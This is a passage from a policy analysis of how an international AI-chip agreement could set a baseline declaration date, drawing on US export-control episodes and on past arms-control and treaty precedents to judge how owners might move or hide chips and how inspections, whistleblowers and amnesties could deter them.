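| US measure | Official notice | What is known about purchases beforehand |
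|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips, October 2022 | None for the best chips, which a letter to Nvidia had restricted in August | No reliable figure for a last-minute rush |
| Wider chip controls, October 2023 | About a month, cut to six days for Nvidia | Orders of about $5 billion by August |
| High-bandwidth memory, December 2024 | About four weeks | Stockpiling by August, total unknown |
| "Diffusion" rule on chip exports worldwide, January 2025 | 120 days | The government abandoned the rule two days before the deadline |
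| H20 chip, April 2025 | None | Nearly $18 billion of H20s since 2024 |
| Remote access to chips abroad, November 2026 | Three days, then 90 days to comply | Attempts to rent capacity; no total |

The first case, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, is the least informative. DeepSeek trained its models partly on chips that China had acquired before the bans, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. Its parent company had assembled a cluster of about 10,000 Nvidia A100s by 2021, before the controls existed. These chips later gave DeepSeek an advantage, but the parent company did not buy them to beat a deadline.

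The evidence that firms anticipated controls is much clearer for 2023. That August, the Financial Times reported that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered about 100,000 of Nvidia's A800 chips, worth about $1 billion, for delivery that year, and another $4 billion of chips for 2024. They feared new controls, which came in October and covered the A800. The US government had planned to give a month's notice, but within a week it told Nvidia that the rule applied immediately. Chips due in 2024 would then have needed a licence. The firms had guessed correctly, but they lost much of the benefit because orders take time to fill.

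Buyers also stockpiled components. Reuters reported in August 2024 that Huawei and Baidu were stockpiling Samsung's high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, in expectation of US curbs. The US announced the rule in December, so Chinese firms had about four months after the first public reports, plus four weeks before companies had to comply.

The diffusion rule, which would have limited chip exports to most of the world, gave the same 120 days' notice as the draft treaty. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but the Trump administration announced on 13 May that it was rescinding the rule. Anyone who had moved chips because of it had spent money for nothing. The probability a in the earlier formula represents this risk, which remains even after a deadline is published.

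The H20 restriction came without warning. By then, China had imported almost $18 billion of H20s, equivalent to about 220,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI. Nvidia's accounts for the quarter to April 2025 show $4.6 billion of H20 sales before the restriction and another $2.5 billion that it could not ship. If sales began in early 2024, buyers bought H20s about 50% faster than average in those last ten weeks. They may have been rushing to buy before a restriction, but DeepSeek's success that January may also have increased demand, and production was probably rising anyway. The $2.5 billion is better evidence of the effect of short notice, because it shows how much a sudden rule can stop.

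The rules have since loosened and tightened several times. Washington lifted the H20 restriction in July 2025, but Beijing then limited imports. The United States later allowed sales of the more powerful H200. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, judged that this would help Chinese AI firms in the short term without changing China's drive to make its own chips. By November 2026 Nvidia was no longer shipping the H200 to China. Because of these changes, buyers have reason to stock up whenever they can, so it is hard to tie a particular purchase to a particular deadline.

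The November 2026 rule also prompted movement after it was announced. It requires data centres in countries such as Singapore, Malaysia and Brazil to obtain US licences for advanced chips if they provide substantial computing capacity to Chinese customers. Sellers then began looking for new buyers for thousands of Nvidia's B300 chips, as Mint's *US closed cloud loophole for China* reported, and the hourly rental price of a B300 fell from $7.72 in late October to $7.19. These were ordinary commercial decisions, but if a declaration duty had been starting at the same time, the chips could have changed owner and country while the register was being drafted.

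### The dies that Huawei stored

Huawei designs China's leading AI chips, the Ascend series, and US rules have barred TSMC from making them since 2020. Huawei nevertheless allegedly obtained more than 2 million dies from TSMC through front companies, according to CSIS, a US think tank. Dies are the bare pieces of silicon that a manufacturer packages with memory to make a working processor.

SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* calls this stock a "die bank" and says Ascend production in 2024 and 2025 would have been much lower without it. A rough calculation supports this. Huawei reportedly aimed to make 400,000 Ascend 910 processors in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. The newer version uses two dies, so that target needed at most 800,000. At that pace, 2 million dies would last at least two and a half years. SemiAnalysis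 expected the stock to run out within nine months, by which time the Chinese manufacturer SMIC would have enough capacity to replace it.

This case is about evading a ban that already existed, so it is weak evidence about the length of notice. What Huawei stored is still relevant, because a state could hold a million dies and few finished processors on the baseline date. It would declare only the processors, and the dies would become AI chips afterwards, when inspectors might take them for new production. Article VI of the draft partly covers this, since it monitors chip production from the making of logic chips and memory through to packaging and assembly. But the register in Article V lists clusters of AI chips, and unpackaged dies have no computing capacity to count. Scher and colleagues leave the exact definition of an AI chip to an annex, which would have to cover stored dies and memory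 for the first count to be complete.

### Capacity that firms rent abroad

Renting a chip in another country changes who uses it without moving it. Tencent has a deal to lease 100,000 processors from the US company Oracle in South-East Asian data centres, and ByteDance and Alibaba are seeking similar leases, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*. At the model's rate of 1,000 chips a day, moving as many chips as Tencent's deal covers would take 100 days. Epoch AI leaves such arrangements out of its smuggling figures because US rules generally permitted them when it made its estimate.

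The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, estimated in October 2026 that remote access could provide about a third of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2027, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs*. Washington restricted that access the following month. Hindustan Times' *China’s AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips* reported that the bankers of Aolani Cloud, a Singapore company that supplies ByteDance, began reassessing plans to finance its purchase of Nvidia chips. Industry insiders told the newspaper that Chinese firms were exploring access through local companies in the United States and Europe. They said this would be risky and that clusters large enough for training would be hard to find.

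If Malaysia joined the agreement, it would have to declare the chips that Tencent rents there, so the worldwide total would be right even if China's register left them out. If Malaysia stayed outside, nobody would have to declare them. But rented capacity is a poor substitute for hidden chips in a secret project. The provider has contracts and payment records, and can cut off the service. The American chip supplier can put pressure on the provider, and in November Washington brought its rule into effect in three days.

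Whether moving early helps also depends on how a rule treats existing arrangements. Before the November restriction, Nvidia told its cloud partners to sell at least 51 percent of their services to non-Chinese firms but exempted existing leases, according to Tom's Hardware. Firms that had signed early apparently got no such advantage under the US government's rule. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors that everyone in China now had less advanced computing to work with "no matter when you actually started leasing". A declaration that counts chips wherever they are on the baseline date would likewise treat early and late movers alike, provided that their chips stayed within the territory it covers.

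### From buying before a ban to hiding before a declaration

The export-control cases support two of the model's assumptions. Chinese firms reacted to expected rules within days in 2026 and months ahead in 2023 and 2024, so the notice period does start before any announcement. They also obtained fewer chips when a rule took effect suddenly, as in 2023 and 2025, when chips went undelivered.

Stockpiling before export bans supports a forecast of stockpiling before a baseline declaration, but it is much weaker evidence about concealment. A firm that buys 100,000 chips before a ban leaves an invoice, a shipping record and a seller with reason to remember the deal. The purchase also adds to the stock that the firm could later declare. To hide those chips, the owner would have to make them disappear from records that other people already hold. None of the firms that rushed to buy had to do that,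 so their purchases cannot be used to estimate a rate of hiding.

Motives also differ. An export ban makes chips scarce, so almost any firm with a use for them gains by buying early. A declaration need not take chips away from anyone, and the owner with the most reason to move or hide them beforehand would be a government planning a forbidden project. Data on company purchases cannot show how such a government would behave.

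Smuggling is a closer comparison because it involves false records. But the smugglers were hiding chips from the United States, and they could sell them openly once the chips reached China. Vendors advertising B200 racks in 2025 offered testing and after-sales support. Anyone who left chips out of a baseline declaration would have to hide them from inspectors, and from everyone who might talk to the inspectors, for as long as the agreement lasted.

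## Setting the baseline date in the past

Governments could agree to declare the chips they held on a day before negotiations began and to account for every change since. If an owner moved chips during the negotiations, the declaration would have to include the move.

### The account and what it catches

The sum is simple:

holdings expected today = holdings on the baseline date + chips acquired − chips exported − chips scrapped

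Suppose a party held 1,000,000 H100-equivalents on the baseline date and has since acquired 200,000, exported 50,000 and scrapped 10,000. It should now have 1,140,000. If it can show inspectors only 1,080,000, it has to explain the other 60,000. It may have sold or scrapped them without keeping records, or it may have hidden them. Inspectors can't tell which from the arithmetic, but they know to ask about the missing 60,000. If the party had only had to declare what it held on the day the agreement began, it could have declared 1,080,000 and inspectors would have found no discrepancy.

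In the earlier illustration, 480 days' notice let an owner move 450,000 chips before the register was due. If the baseline date fell before those 480 days began, the party would have to report all 450,000 movements. It could still ship chips abroad, but it would have to name the recipient. If the recipient were in another member state, the shipment would appear in that state's account too. If one party reported sending 50,000 chips and the other reported receiving 30,000, inspectors would know to look for the other 20,000.

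Dispersal and relabelling would also lose most of their value. A cluster split up after the baseline date was still above the threshold on that date. If a party has since relabelled a rack of AI chips as "office computing" in its inventory, it would have to explain the change.

The account has to track each type of chip separately and include serial numbers where they exist. If it lumped all processors together, a party could show 60,000 slow old ones in place of 60,000 H100s. As Scher and colleagues note, the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 listed the warships to be scrapped by name, which prevented that kind of substitution.

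The table extends the example to show which false accounts the sum would expose.

| What the party did | Past holdings it declares | Scrap it reports | Expected today | Shown today | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declared everything | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 1,140,000 | 1,140,000 | 0 |
| Hid 60,000 after the date | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 1,140,000 | 1,080,000 | 60,000 |
| Hid 60,000 and understated its past holdings | 940,000 | 10,000 | 1,080,000 | 1,080,000 | 0 |
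| Hid 60,000 and overstated its scrap | 1,000,000 | 70,000 | 1,080,000 | 1,080,000 | 0 |

A past date therefore catches only parties that moved chips without also falsifying their earlier figures. To catch the rest, inspectors would need outside evidence, such as foreign manufacturers' sales records or another government's estimate from the time. Baker describes two contrasting nuclear cases. North Korea submitted false reports, which the International Atomic Energy Agency discovered with the help of tips from other states. South Africa chose to dismantle its weapons programme cooperatively, and the agency learned from that process what checking for undeclared facilities requires.

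False scrap claims are a particular problem because nobody certified the destruction of chips before the agreement. An account covering that period would need its own version of the draft treaty's rule on broken chips, perhaps allowing a deduction only where the owner can produce the dead chip or a recycler's invoice with serial numbers. Honest owners who had thrown chips away would then have chips they couldn't account for. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments buy broken chips at a reduced price so that they can certify their destruction. If governments began doing this before an agreement, more evidence would survive.

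Nobody appears to have published a proposal to count AI chips from a past date. The 120-day period in Scher and colleagues' draft starts when the agreement enters into force, and the chip accounts that Baker describes begin with the parties' first reports. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes first locating chips, through self-reports and inspections or by watching the factories, and then monitoring them.

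The staged path that Scher and colleagues sketch comes closest to setting the baseline date in the past. In its second stage, before any cap exists, the United States and China would exchange confidential yearly disclosures that include the location and capacity of data centres. A later agreement could take one of those disclosures as its starting figure. This would help as the Soviet figures for July 1988 helped Western analysts in 1990. But a government that expected its disclosure to become a baseline would already have a reason to understate it.

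### Whether a treaty may look back

Under Article 28 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty does not bind a party in relation to acts, facts or situations that were over before the treaty entered into force for that party, unless the treaty shows a different intention or the parties establish one in some other way. One sentence in the treaty naming a past baseline date would be enough to show that intention. The United States is not a party to the convention but accepts much of it as customary law.

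A duty to report past events may not need this exception, because a party breaks it by submitting a false account after the agreement has entered into force. Likewise, if chips are still in a secret warehouse, that situation has not ended. The exception matters more if the agreement penalises the earlier movement itself, or obliges a party to recover chips that it lawfully sold.

National law may set stricter limits on punishing individuals retroactively. The US Constitution, for example, forbids retroactive criminal laws. Congress could make it a crime to file a false history of chip sales, but it could not imprison someone for a sale that was legal at the time.

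### Two rules that look back

The Chemical Weapons Convention entered into force in 1997 but requires declarations going back to 1 January 1946. Under *Article III*, as published by the OPCW, the convention's inspectorate, a state has 30 days after joining to declare the chemical weapons it possesses and whether it has transferred or received any, "directly or indirectly", since that date. It must also declare any production equipment it has transferred or received since then, and any production facility it has had in that period, including ones that no longer exist.

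Governments had more than four years to prepare for the thirty-day deadline, because negotiators had finished the text in September 1992. Under an ordinary baseline, a state could have given weapons away during those years and then declared nothing, but the 1946 rule required it to report the transfer. "Indirectly" also covers a transfer through an intermediary, which would be useful in an agreement about chips because smugglers have relied on front companies.

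The convention does not, however, require states to declare how many weapons they held in 1946, so inspectors cannot add later changes to a starting figure and compare the result with present stocks. It is still a precedent for making states document past movements.

The Montreal Protocol, signed in September 1987, set its limits on ozone-depleting gases relative to 1986, so producers could no longer raise their baseline sales. Chinese refrigerant makers later learned their baseline years in advance and could still raise their sales in those years. But the Montreal baseline measured a year's flow of gas, which is easier to reconstruct than a stock of privately owned AI accelerators.

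The convention's negotiators seem to have chosen 1946 because it roughly separates weapons left over from the two world wars from the arsenals that the convention was meant to eliminate. In the text reproduced by Ireland's Department of Foreign Affairs, "old" chemical weapons are those produced before 1925, or between 1925 and 1946 if they have since deteriorated beyond use. States report what information they have about these under separate rules. They may leave out of their declarations any weapons they buried on their own territory before 1977, if these remain buried, and weapons dumped at sea before 1985. A chip agreement might similarly exempt hardware scrapped before a certain year.

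The European Union applies a past date to private companies. The European Parliament's *Deforestation Regulation* allows covered goods into the EU market only if they come from land that has not been deforested or degraded since 31 December 2020. The regulation entered into force on 29 June 2023, two and a half years after that cut-off. The European Commission proposed it in November 2021, so landowners who cleared forest in response could not sell covered goods from that land in the EU. Landowners did have some warning before the cut-off, because the Parliament had called for such a law in October 2020.

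The European Parliament's *Deforestation law* reports that the EU later postponed the rules by one year, which gave large companies until 30 December 2025 to comply. A further amending text from the European Parliament (2025) was meant to simplify the rules after businesses and trading partners complained about their complexity. The cut-off date did not change. At the end of December 2025, the law firm Baker McKenzie (2025) still gave it as 31 December 2020.

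This separation would be useful in a chip agreement. Under an ordinary baseline, giving companies longer to prepare an accurate register also gives them longer to move chips. If the baseline date were in the past, governments could allow a year for the paperwork without letting anyone legitimately remove chips from the count. The extra time would still help a party that was forging its records.

The deforestation rules are weak evidence that a past cut-off date changes behaviour. Until 2023 a landowner had to guess whether the proposal would become law, and afterwards the compliance deadline moved. Even if clearing fell after 2020, crop prices or national policing might explain it. Past land use is also easier to check, because an inspector can compare satellite images of a field from before and after the cut-off, while no such archive exists for the contents of server rooms.

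### Choosing the date

The baseline date has to come before the first credible proposal, or owners will already have reacted to the proposal. It also has to be recent enough that the records and chips still exist. Suppose that governments first hint at a count on 1 July 2028, open talks on 1 January 2029 and bring an agreement into force on 1 January 2030. Suppose also that chips last four years and that, on any given day, their ages are evenly spread.

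| Baseline date | Warning before that date | History to reconstruct | Chips from that date still working in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2030 (entry into force) | 18 months | None | 100% |
| 1 January 2029 (talks open) | 6 months | 1 year | 75% |
| 31 December 2027 | None | 2 years | 50% |
| 31 December 2025 | None | 4 years | 0% |

On these assumptions, 31 December 2027 is the best of the four dates. Moving it back another two years would add two years of invoices to check without adding any working chips to the count. It would also make hidden chips easier to pass off as retired. If a party held 1,000,000 chips and a quarter of them wore out each year, it would have 500,000 retired chips to document after two years, and could easily include a secret stock of 60,000 in that number. This is a strong argument for a recent date and for demanding evidence that retired chips were destroyed.

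Scher and colleagues expect verifiers to collect sales records from manufacturers and distributors for "the previous few years", which fits a look-back of about two years. The end of an accounting year is a convenient baseline date because companies have already counted their assets for it. Chinese law makes the accounting year the calendar year. Companies elsewhere often end theirs in another month and would have to adjust their figures to a 31 December baseline.

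US export guidance already contains a look-back date for chips, but it is used to screen customers. Mondaq's *BIS Reverses Course on AI Diffusion Rule* summarises advice that the Commerce Department gave exporters in May 2025. One of the warning signs is a customer that never bought advanced chips before October 2022, when US controls began. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai interprets this as a guard against shell companies. The test is easy to apply because exporters only need to check whether a firm was a real buyer before there was any reason to pretend. October 2022 would be much too early as a baseline for counting chips, since the H100 was only just reaching customers.

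It is harder to decide when a proposal becomes credible. Baker described chip accounts in 2023, and Scher and colleagues published a draft treaty in 2025, but no government had adopted either idea by December 2026. A very cautious owner might have started preparing anyway. Officials who plan to propose a count know about it before the public does, so the date should precede their planning as well as the first press report.

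Governments would also bargain over the date. If quotas depended on the baseline, a country that had recently bought many chips would want a late date, and its rivals would want an early one. Governments could avoid some of this bargaining by using the past date only to check each country's account of its chips and basing quotas on something else. Disputes over the date can arise very late in negotiations, as in the 1990 talks on conventional forces, when the US proposed an earlier baseline at the last minute.

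### Objections and how far the replies go

Many owners could not produce a history of their chips. Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that millions of AI chips already existed and that, to their knowledge, nobody had tracked them centrally. They hoped that political will, new laws and the small number of manufacturers would make it possible to find a significant fraction of them. Manufacturers' records can fill some of the gaps in buyers' records, but they usually cover only the first sale, and a chip may have had several owners since.

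A margin of error would excuse honest mistakes, but 5 percent of 1,140,000 H100-equivalents is 57,000. On the training-time assumptions used earlier, a cluster of that size could reach the draft's prohibition level of 10²⁴ operations in about five hours. Inspectors should therefore use the margin to decide how urgently to ask about a discrepancy, and parties should have to explain even discrepancies within it. If they didn't have to, parties with poor records would have more room to hide chips than parties with good ones.

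Armed forces and intelligence agencies may have bought chips secretly, and a past baseline date could reveal more about them than an ordinary declaration would, including how fast they built up their stock and which suppliers they used. States have accepted some disclosure of this kind. Scher and colleagues point to START I, under which Washington and Moscow exchanged site diagrams and coordinates for their strategic weapons in a classified agreement. A chip agreement could likewise keep military accounts confidential and require yearly totals without suppliers' names. That would make honest disclosure easier, but a government with a forbidden project would still have the strongest reason to falsify its past figure and the best means of doing so.

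Most companies that moved chips would have done so for ordinary reasons. The sellers who looked for new buyers for their B300 processors after the US restriction of November 2026 were trying to protect their income. Inspectors need not treat them as suspects because the baseline date is in the past. If a seller can name the buyer and show a contract, inspectors can move the chips from the seller's account to the buyer's. This is harder when the buyer has since gone bankrupt, or was a dealer who kept no list. Inspectors might have to leave such cases open for years, and a rule that treated every open case as a violation would punish unlucky companies as well as those that hid chips.

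Chips resold to countries outside the agreement are a larger weakness. In the worked sum, the 50,000 exported chips could all be in a non-member state, where no inspector could visit them, and the account would still balance. With documentation, other governments would at least know where to look and whom to press. The agreement could also count chips by ownership, not just location. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state declares the weapons it owns or possesses as well as those on its territory, and reports weapons that another state keeps there. A similar rule would require a company in a member state to declare servers that it had shipped to a subsidiary abroad, but would not cover a genuine sale to an independent foreign buyer. Governments could still bargain over chips that had already left, as they did when the Soviet Union pledged to destroy some of the equipment it had moved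 east.

Finally, owners may learn to expect a past baseline date. If everyone assumes that any agreement will look back two years, those who want to hide chips will try to do so three years ahead. This would make a past date less effective, but anyone hiding chips that early is betting on both the agreement and the date. In the earlier illustration, a commercial owner gained from hiding chips only if it thought an agreement more than 27 percent likely, while the threshold for a government with a strategic aim was only 2 percent. Suppose both see a 40 percent chance of an agreement, and a 50 percent chance that chips hidden today would predate the baseline it sets. If hiding chips after the baseline date gains them nothing, the chance that chips hidden today would benefit them is 20 percent, which is below the company's threshold but above the government's.

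Washington and Beijing could reduce the guesswork by announcing, before any talks, that a future agreement would use the day of the announcement as its baseline date. Nobody outside the two governments would have advance notice, and companies would know which records to keep. But the two governments would have to agree on a date while they still disagreed about whether to count chips.

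## What later checks do to the decision to hide

Even if the baseline date is set in the past, inspectors can catch false declarations only by later comparing the declared figures with other evidence. Those checks also influence what owners do before the declaration. An owner who hides chips during the notice period must keep them hidden for as long as the chips work or the agreement lasts, so the chance of discovery in the earlier payoff formula is cumulative over several years. The owner has to estimate that chance before inspections begin.

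### How the risk builds up

Suppose inspectors have a chance h of finding a hidden stock in any one month, and each month is independent of the others. Then:

chance of discovery within n months = 1 − (1 − h)ⁿ

If h is 2 percent a month, for example, inspectors have a 22 percent chance of finding the stock within one year, 52 percent within three and 70 percent within five. In the earlier example, a commercial owner who faced seizure and a $20 billion penalty gained from hiding 100,000 chips only if the total chance of discovery was below 11 percent, a limit it would pass in the sixth month. The limit for the government that valued each chip at $300,000 was 59 percent, which takes about 44 months to reach. Many of the chips would have worn out by then, so the same inspections would deter the company but probably not the government.

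The risk that later checks pose to an owner who hides chips depends as much on the owner's plans as on the inspectors' skill. On the training times given earlier, 100,000 H100-equivalents need 117 days to perform 10²⁷ operations, and the chance of discovery in that time is about 7 percent. A stock of 10,000 needs a little over three years, and the chance is more than 50 percent. But those 10,000 chips could reach the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations in little more than a day, with almost no risk of discovery, and the owner would still have the finished model if the chips were later lost. Later checks work best against owners who need years to train a model on a small stock, and against those who store chips for a future emergency.

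The smooth build-up depends on the risk of discovery being the same every month. Suppose instead that half of all hidden stocks are so well hidden that inspectors will never find them, while the other half face a 4 percent chance of discovery each month. The average monthly chance still starts at 2 percent, but after three years inspectors will have found 38 percent of the stocks instead of 52 percent, and they can never find more than half. An owner whose stock has gone undiscovered for three years can reasonably conclude that it is probably one of the well-hidden ones.

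The monthly chance of detection could also rise. Baker notes that nuclear inspections at first covered only research reactors and later covered all of a state's nuclear facilities. He recommends starting AI verification with an incomplete system whose legal powers let governments close its gaps quickly when they want to. An owner who hides chips because inspections look weak in the first year is also betting that they will still be weak in the fifth year.

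### Chips that age in hiding

Chips fail, and the owner of a hidden stock cannot easily replace them. Suppose 10 percent fail each year, and the hidden stock starts at 100,000 chips, when all parties together have declared 10 million. The table shows what happens to the stock under two agreements if inspectors do not find it. Under the first, the declared total doubles every year. Under the second, all production stops and the declared total shrinks, assuming declared chips fail at the same rate as hidden ones.

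| Years after the declaration | Chance that inspectors have found the stock | Hidden chips still working | Size relative to declared chips, production continuing | Size relative to declared chips, production stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100,000 | 1% | 1% |
| 1 | 22% | 90,000 | 0.45% | 1% |
| 3 | 52% | 73,000 | 0.09% | 1% |
| 5 | 70% | 59,000 | 0.02% | 1% |

If production continues, a hidden stock soon becomes trivial compared with what everyone owns openly, so a government hoping to match its rivals gains little by hiding chips. If production stops, the stock keeps its relative size and could even grow in relative terms, because stored chips probably last longer than chips running day and night. The draft by Scher and colleagues lies between these cases, because it allows worn-out declared chips to be replaced. Under it, a hidden stock would shrink from 1 percent of the declared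 total to 0.73 percent in three years.

Relative size matters less if the danger comes from what a hidden stock can do on its own. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given AI capability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued and the hider learned of every improvement, the 73,000 chips left after three years could do work that would have taken about 2 million chips at the start. If restrictions on research held the improvement to 10 percent a year, the same chips could do the work of about 97,000. An agreement that stopped chip production but left research alone would give owners the strongest reason to hide chips, because the hidden stock would keep its relative size and become more useful every year.

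### What raises the monthly chance

A challenge inspection is a short-notice visit to a site that the party has not declared or that another party suspects. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals, six of which include such inspections, but they class the inspections as a way to check known facilities, not to find hidden ones. That is fair, since inspectors need to know where to go. If they can make 20 visits a year and 10,000 buildings might contain a hidden cluster, their chance of picking the right one in a year is 0.2 percent. If a tip narrows the list to 50 buildings, it is 40 percent.

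Challenge inspections affect the decision to hide mainly by making a tip more dangerous. A government that could otherwise deny an accusation has to either clear the building before the inspectors arrive, which would be hard with thousands of chips and their cooling equipment, or refuse entry and accept the consequences. The notice given for each visit and the political bar to requesting one therefore both matter. Baker notes that visits to suspected nuclear sites became much more frequent under the stronger safeguards agreements, which lowered that bar.

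Most tips would come from people. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective for checking many kinds of claim, and five of the eight proposals include protection for whistleblowers. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 people know about a hidden site and that each has a 0.1 percent chance in any month of telling someone who will pass it on. The chance that at least one does so is 2 percent a month. If 100 people know, it is 9.5 percent a month and 70 percent over the first year. A hider can employ fewer people, but that slows the project and leaves the chips exposed for longer.

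Rewards make each person more likely to talk. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the money it collects in large fraud cases. At 10 percent, the reward for exposing $3 billion of hidden chips would be $300 million. A company that tried to match this for all 20 people would spend $6 billion, twice what the chips are worth. A government has cheaper ways to keep people quiet, including threats against their families, so a reward would need to come with a safe way out of the country. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* of the paper by Scher and Thiergart adds that interviews with insiders could be arranged in advance. If inspectors routinely interview everyone in certain jobs, an employee can talk to them without attracting suspicion.

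Production totals also put pressure on the hider. Manufacturers know roughly how many chips they have made, and that number should equal the chips everyone has declared plus those that owners can prove they scrapped. A secret stock of 60,000 chips would be about 1 percent of the 4.5 million that Epoch AI could not trace to a named company, but 60 percent of the unexplained chips if other owners' declarations reduced that number to 100,000. Each honest declaration therefore makes a hidden stock harder to overlook. The total cannot show where the missing chips are, but a gap that never closes gives inspectors a reason to keep looking. This check works poorly for chips from factories that the hiding state controls.

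Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, partly because new training methods could let many small sites work together. But technology that makes a chip report its own location would do little to expose a hidden stock, because the owner could decline to install the software, as Scher and colleagues point out.

Penalties can also grow with time. A fixed penalty gives an owner who has already hidden chips no reason to stop, because the fine is the same in the thirteenth month as in the first. If the fine rose by $50 million for each month of concealment, every extra month would cost the owner more, but after three years the owner would owe $1.8 billion for confessing and might prefer to keep quiet. Growing penalties work only if owners who come forward pay little.

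### Correction windows and amnesties

A correction window lets a party amend its declaration without penalty for a fixed period. An amnesty similarly lets companies and individuals report chips they had failed to declare without risking prosecution. Both would bring in chips that owners had left out by accident. They would also help governments that had hidden chips only because they expected their rivals to do so. Once the other side's declaration proved credible, such a government could correct its own without public humiliation.

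The conditions matter more than the forgiveness. Take the company from the earlier example, with 100,000 hidden chips worth $3 billion, and suppose it sees a 22 percent chance that inspectors will find them and impose a $2 billion fine. Staying hidden is worth about $1.9 billion to it:

0.78 × $3 billion − 0.22 × $2 billion = $1.9 billion

If the company can keep using the chips for permitted work worth $2 billion after coming forward, it will come forward as long as the late fee is below $100 million. If the authorities would seize the chips without compensation, it will stay hidden even if there is no fee. With a $20 billion fine, staying hidden would be worth less than nothing, so the company would come forward even if it lost the chips. An amnesty is therefore much more attractive when the penalty for being caught outside it is severe.

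Australia's gun buyback of 1996–97 is a loose precedent for paying people to come forward. The government gave owners of newly banned firearms about a year to hand them in, paid compensation, and collected roughly 650,000 guns. Unlike AI chips, the guns could not earn their owners billions of dollars, and no foreign government was hiding them.

The 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe is a closer precedent for a correction window between governments. American officials puzzled by the Soviet figures pointed out that Moscow could correct them for 90 days without penalty, according to the Los Angeles Times' *22 Nations Sign Pact to Slash Europe Arsenals*. One official told the newspaper that several parts of the data did not add up. The biggest problem was the number of sites open to inspection. The United States had expected more than 1,900, but the total was less than half that. Because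 the figures were still provisional, President Bush could sign the treaty while his officials challenged them.

The correction window ran until about mid-February 1991. By then Moscow had agreed to count several hundred of the weapons it had left out, but it had not restored the missing inspection sites, and the dispute over nearly 5,500 other weapons lasted until June. The window resolved the points Moscow was willing to concede, but resolving the rest took pressure from governments that held up ratification.

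A correction window can also reward waiting. If owners know that one is coming, they can leave chips out of the first declaration, see what inspectors ask about, and then add only those that inspectors seem to know about. The Soviet government heard American objections before its figures became final, although there is no evidence that it planned its declaration around them. A series of amnesties would be worse, because each one would lead owners to expect another.

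Verifiers could reduce this problem by keeping their own estimates secret until the window closes. They could also refuse forgiveness for any site already under investigation, and ensure that a late correction leaves a party slightly worse off than prompt declaration would. Keeping estimates secret conflicts with a useful feature of the 1990 arrangement, which let officials raise doubts early without making accusations. As a reasonable compromise, verifiers could ask open questions during the window, such as how a party counted chips in its universities, without revealing a suspected address.

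### Five declarations that inspectors later tested

Governments have submitted false or incomplete arms declarations, and some of these cases show how long a stock can stay hidden. All of them concern nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, so they apply to chips only by analogy.

| State | What it declared | What came to light | How | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea | About 90 grams of plutonium, in May 1992 | Evidence of more plutonium than that | Chemical analysis and satellite images | Less than a year to establish the mismatch; the true amount remained unknown |
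| Iraq | Some missiles and chemical weapons in April 1991, but no nuclear or biological weapons programme | Both programmes, and more missiles and chemical weapons | Inspections, defectors, documents and import records | Three months for the nuclear programme, four years for the biological one |
| Libya | About 25 tonnes of mustard agent, in 2004 | Several hundred shells and bombs filled with mustard agent | A new government declared them | More than seven years |
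| Syria | About 1,300 tonnes of chemical agents and ingredients, in 2013 | Undeclared research, production and agents | Samples, interviews and documents | Questions from 2014, most of them still open in 2024 |
| South Africa | All its nuclear material, but not its past weapons programme, in 1991 | Six nuclear weapons that it had already dismantled | The president announced them, and inspectors checked the records | 17 months until the announcement, about two years for the main checks |

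North Korea told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that it had separated its plutonium from damaged fuel in a single operation in 1990. Inspectors took samples from its equipment and waste. Plutonium slowly decays into americium, so the ratio of the two indicates when someone separated the plutonium. The samples pointed to several operations over different years. American satellite images also showed two sites that appeared to hold undeclared waste, one of which the North Koreans had tried to disguise. In February 1993, the IAEA demanded a special inspection to get access to the sites. North Korea refused and announced the following month that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

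Detection had worked quickly, but the consequences were mild. In 1994 the United States agreed to arrange two power reactors and supplies of fuel oil for North Korea in return for a freeze on its plutonium programme, and put off the question of the missing plutonium. That spring North Korea had also unloaded the fuel from its reactor in a way that destroyed much of the evidence of how it had operated. The chance of discovery (p) had been high, but the loss (L) had turned out to be negotiable. Koopmanschap and Barten say their analysis does not cover what response would deter a violation, so even a good way of finding chips would leave open how to deter states from hiding them.

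Iraq had to declare its banned weapons within 15 days under the UN Security Council resolution that set the terms of the 1991 ceasefire. It denied having a nuclear weapons programme, but in June inspectors photographed lorries carrying uranium-enrichment equipment away from a site they were trying to enter. In July Iraq admitted the enrichment work. It hid its biological programme for longer. Inspectors from UNSCOM, the UN commission for Iraq's other banned weapons, found that it had imported nearly 40 tonnes of growth medium for bacteria, far more than its hospitals could have used. Faced with this evidence, Iraq admitted in July 1995 that it had made biological agents. A month later Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had run the weapons programmes, defected to Jordan, and Iraq released many more documents.

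In the summer of 1991 Iraq secretly destroyed many undeclared weapons and kept few records. It admitted this in March 1992 but could not prove how much it had destroyed. Inspectors dug up fragments of missiles and bombs, which confirmed some of the destruction, but the quantities never fully matched Iraq's account. In late 2002 Iraq truthfully said it had no stockpile, but its declaration of about 12,000 pages persuaded few governments. The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003. The following year the Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country, concluded that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stockpile in 1991. The group also found that Saddam had wanted Iran to believe he might still have such weapons, so missing records were only part of the reason governments doubted Iraq.

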